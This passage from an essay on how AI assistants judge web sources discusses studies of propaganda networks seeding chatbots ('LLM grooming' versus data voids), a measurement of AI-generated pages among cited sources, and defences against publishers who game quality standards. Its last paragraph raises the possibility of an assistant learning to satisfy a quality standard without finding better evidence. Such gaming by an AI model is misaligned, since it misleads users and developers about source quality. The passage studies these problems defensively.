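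Alyukov and colleagues found much lower rates later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* In their smaller test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's websites. The references mostly appeared when the question closely matched a claim that better sources had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that a data void (a lack of credible pages on a subject) explained the references better than deliberate manipulation of the models did.

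The two tests used different questions, so the rates aren't directly comparable. The explanations also overlap, because a propagandist who can't outrank a national newspaper has good reason to publish on topics that newspapers haven't covered. An assistant can use a page standard to recognize the Pravda article as a bad source, but the standard can't supply a better one. The assistant needs to be allowed to answer that it has found no credible evidence, and NewsGuard's and Alyukov's questions would be a good test of whether it does.

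### How many cited pages are AI-generated

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often assistants cite AI-generated pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment, using the same web interfaces as ordinary users. The assistants cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of these and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. It flagged 3,056 pages, or about 16%.

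The share varied from 7.3% of ChatGPT's sources to 27.8% of Copilot's. By topic, it was highest for health.

The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-generated. This estimate assumes that all 105 articles were AI-generated, which the researchers couldn't confirm.

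Neither figure measures how many sources are bad. Some flagged pages were on a US government archive of medical research, where scientists may have used AI to improve their English. A language model can also write an accurate page about flu, and an expert can check it. The study didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate, so it can't show whether they made the answers worse.

The study does show how little a reader could find out from the pages themselves. The researchers looked for a statement about the use of AI on 200 of the flagged pages and found none. A rater or an AI assistant judging effort and authorship from the text would have to guess.

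Most of the flagged pages came from obscure websites. The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. Well over half of the websites were cited only once. Reputation research would often find nothing about websites like these. An assistant that avoided them would cite far fewer AI-generated pages, but it would also exclude the retired botanist's page about mosses.

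### Secrecy, revision and costly checks

To protect a standard, it would be better for developers to publish the rules and keep only the test questions and detection methods private than to keep the whole standard secret. Google kept some secrecy when it published its full manual in 2015, saying it would not update the public version with every change. But earlier editions had leaked repeatedly, and a publisher doesn't need the text if it can alter a page and see whether assistants cite the page more often. Secrecy also makes it harder for people to accept the standard as fair, which premise 7 requires.

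Revising a standard often helps only if the revisions come faster than publishers can imitate it. The January 2025 edition of the manual came more than ten months after the previous one, according to Search Engine Roundtable, and the current edition is almost 15 months old. Someone who mass-produces websites can change tactics within days. Google updates its spam detection more often than the manual and had released three spam updates in 2026 by August, as Rijo reports. An assistant would also need software that changes faster than its written standard.

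Checks that are costly to fake offer more lasting protection. Let *g* be what a publisher gains from a fake sign that nobody detects, *c* the cost of faking it, and *d* the probability of detection. Faking doesn't pay if

*g* × (1 − *d*) < *c*

If a fake reviewer brings in $500 and costs $5 to invent, the assistant would have to detect more than 99% of fakes to make them unprofitable. If the assistant requires a sign of credibility that costs $300 to fake, detecting just over 40% is enough.

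A publisher caught faking pages can also lose income from its honest ones. If detection makes the assistant stop citing honest pages that earn the publisher $500, the expected loss is 500 × *d* on top of the $5, and detecting half of the $5 fakes is enough to deter the publisher. This doesn't deter a publisher that uses a new web address for every batch of pages, because it has no reputation to lose, so an assistant should be slower to trust websites without a history.

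Costly signs might include a recommendation from a professional society, a real entry in a medical register and a long record of claims that turned out to be right. Author boxes, reference lists and polished prose are now easy to produce. Premise 6 is therefore false for most of what a page displays about itself, and more plausible for evidence from people the publisher doesn't control. But costly signs also burden honest publishers. The botanist may be unable to get one, so an assistant should demand them only where an error could do serious harm.

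Developers should also keep a separate measure that publishers and the assistant can't optimize for. For example, specialists could check a new random sample of cited claims every month, without releasing the sample or using the results for training. If the Page Quality scores of cited pages keep rising while the share of accurate claims stays the same, either publishers have learned to imitate the standard or the assistant has learned to satisfy it without finding better evidence.
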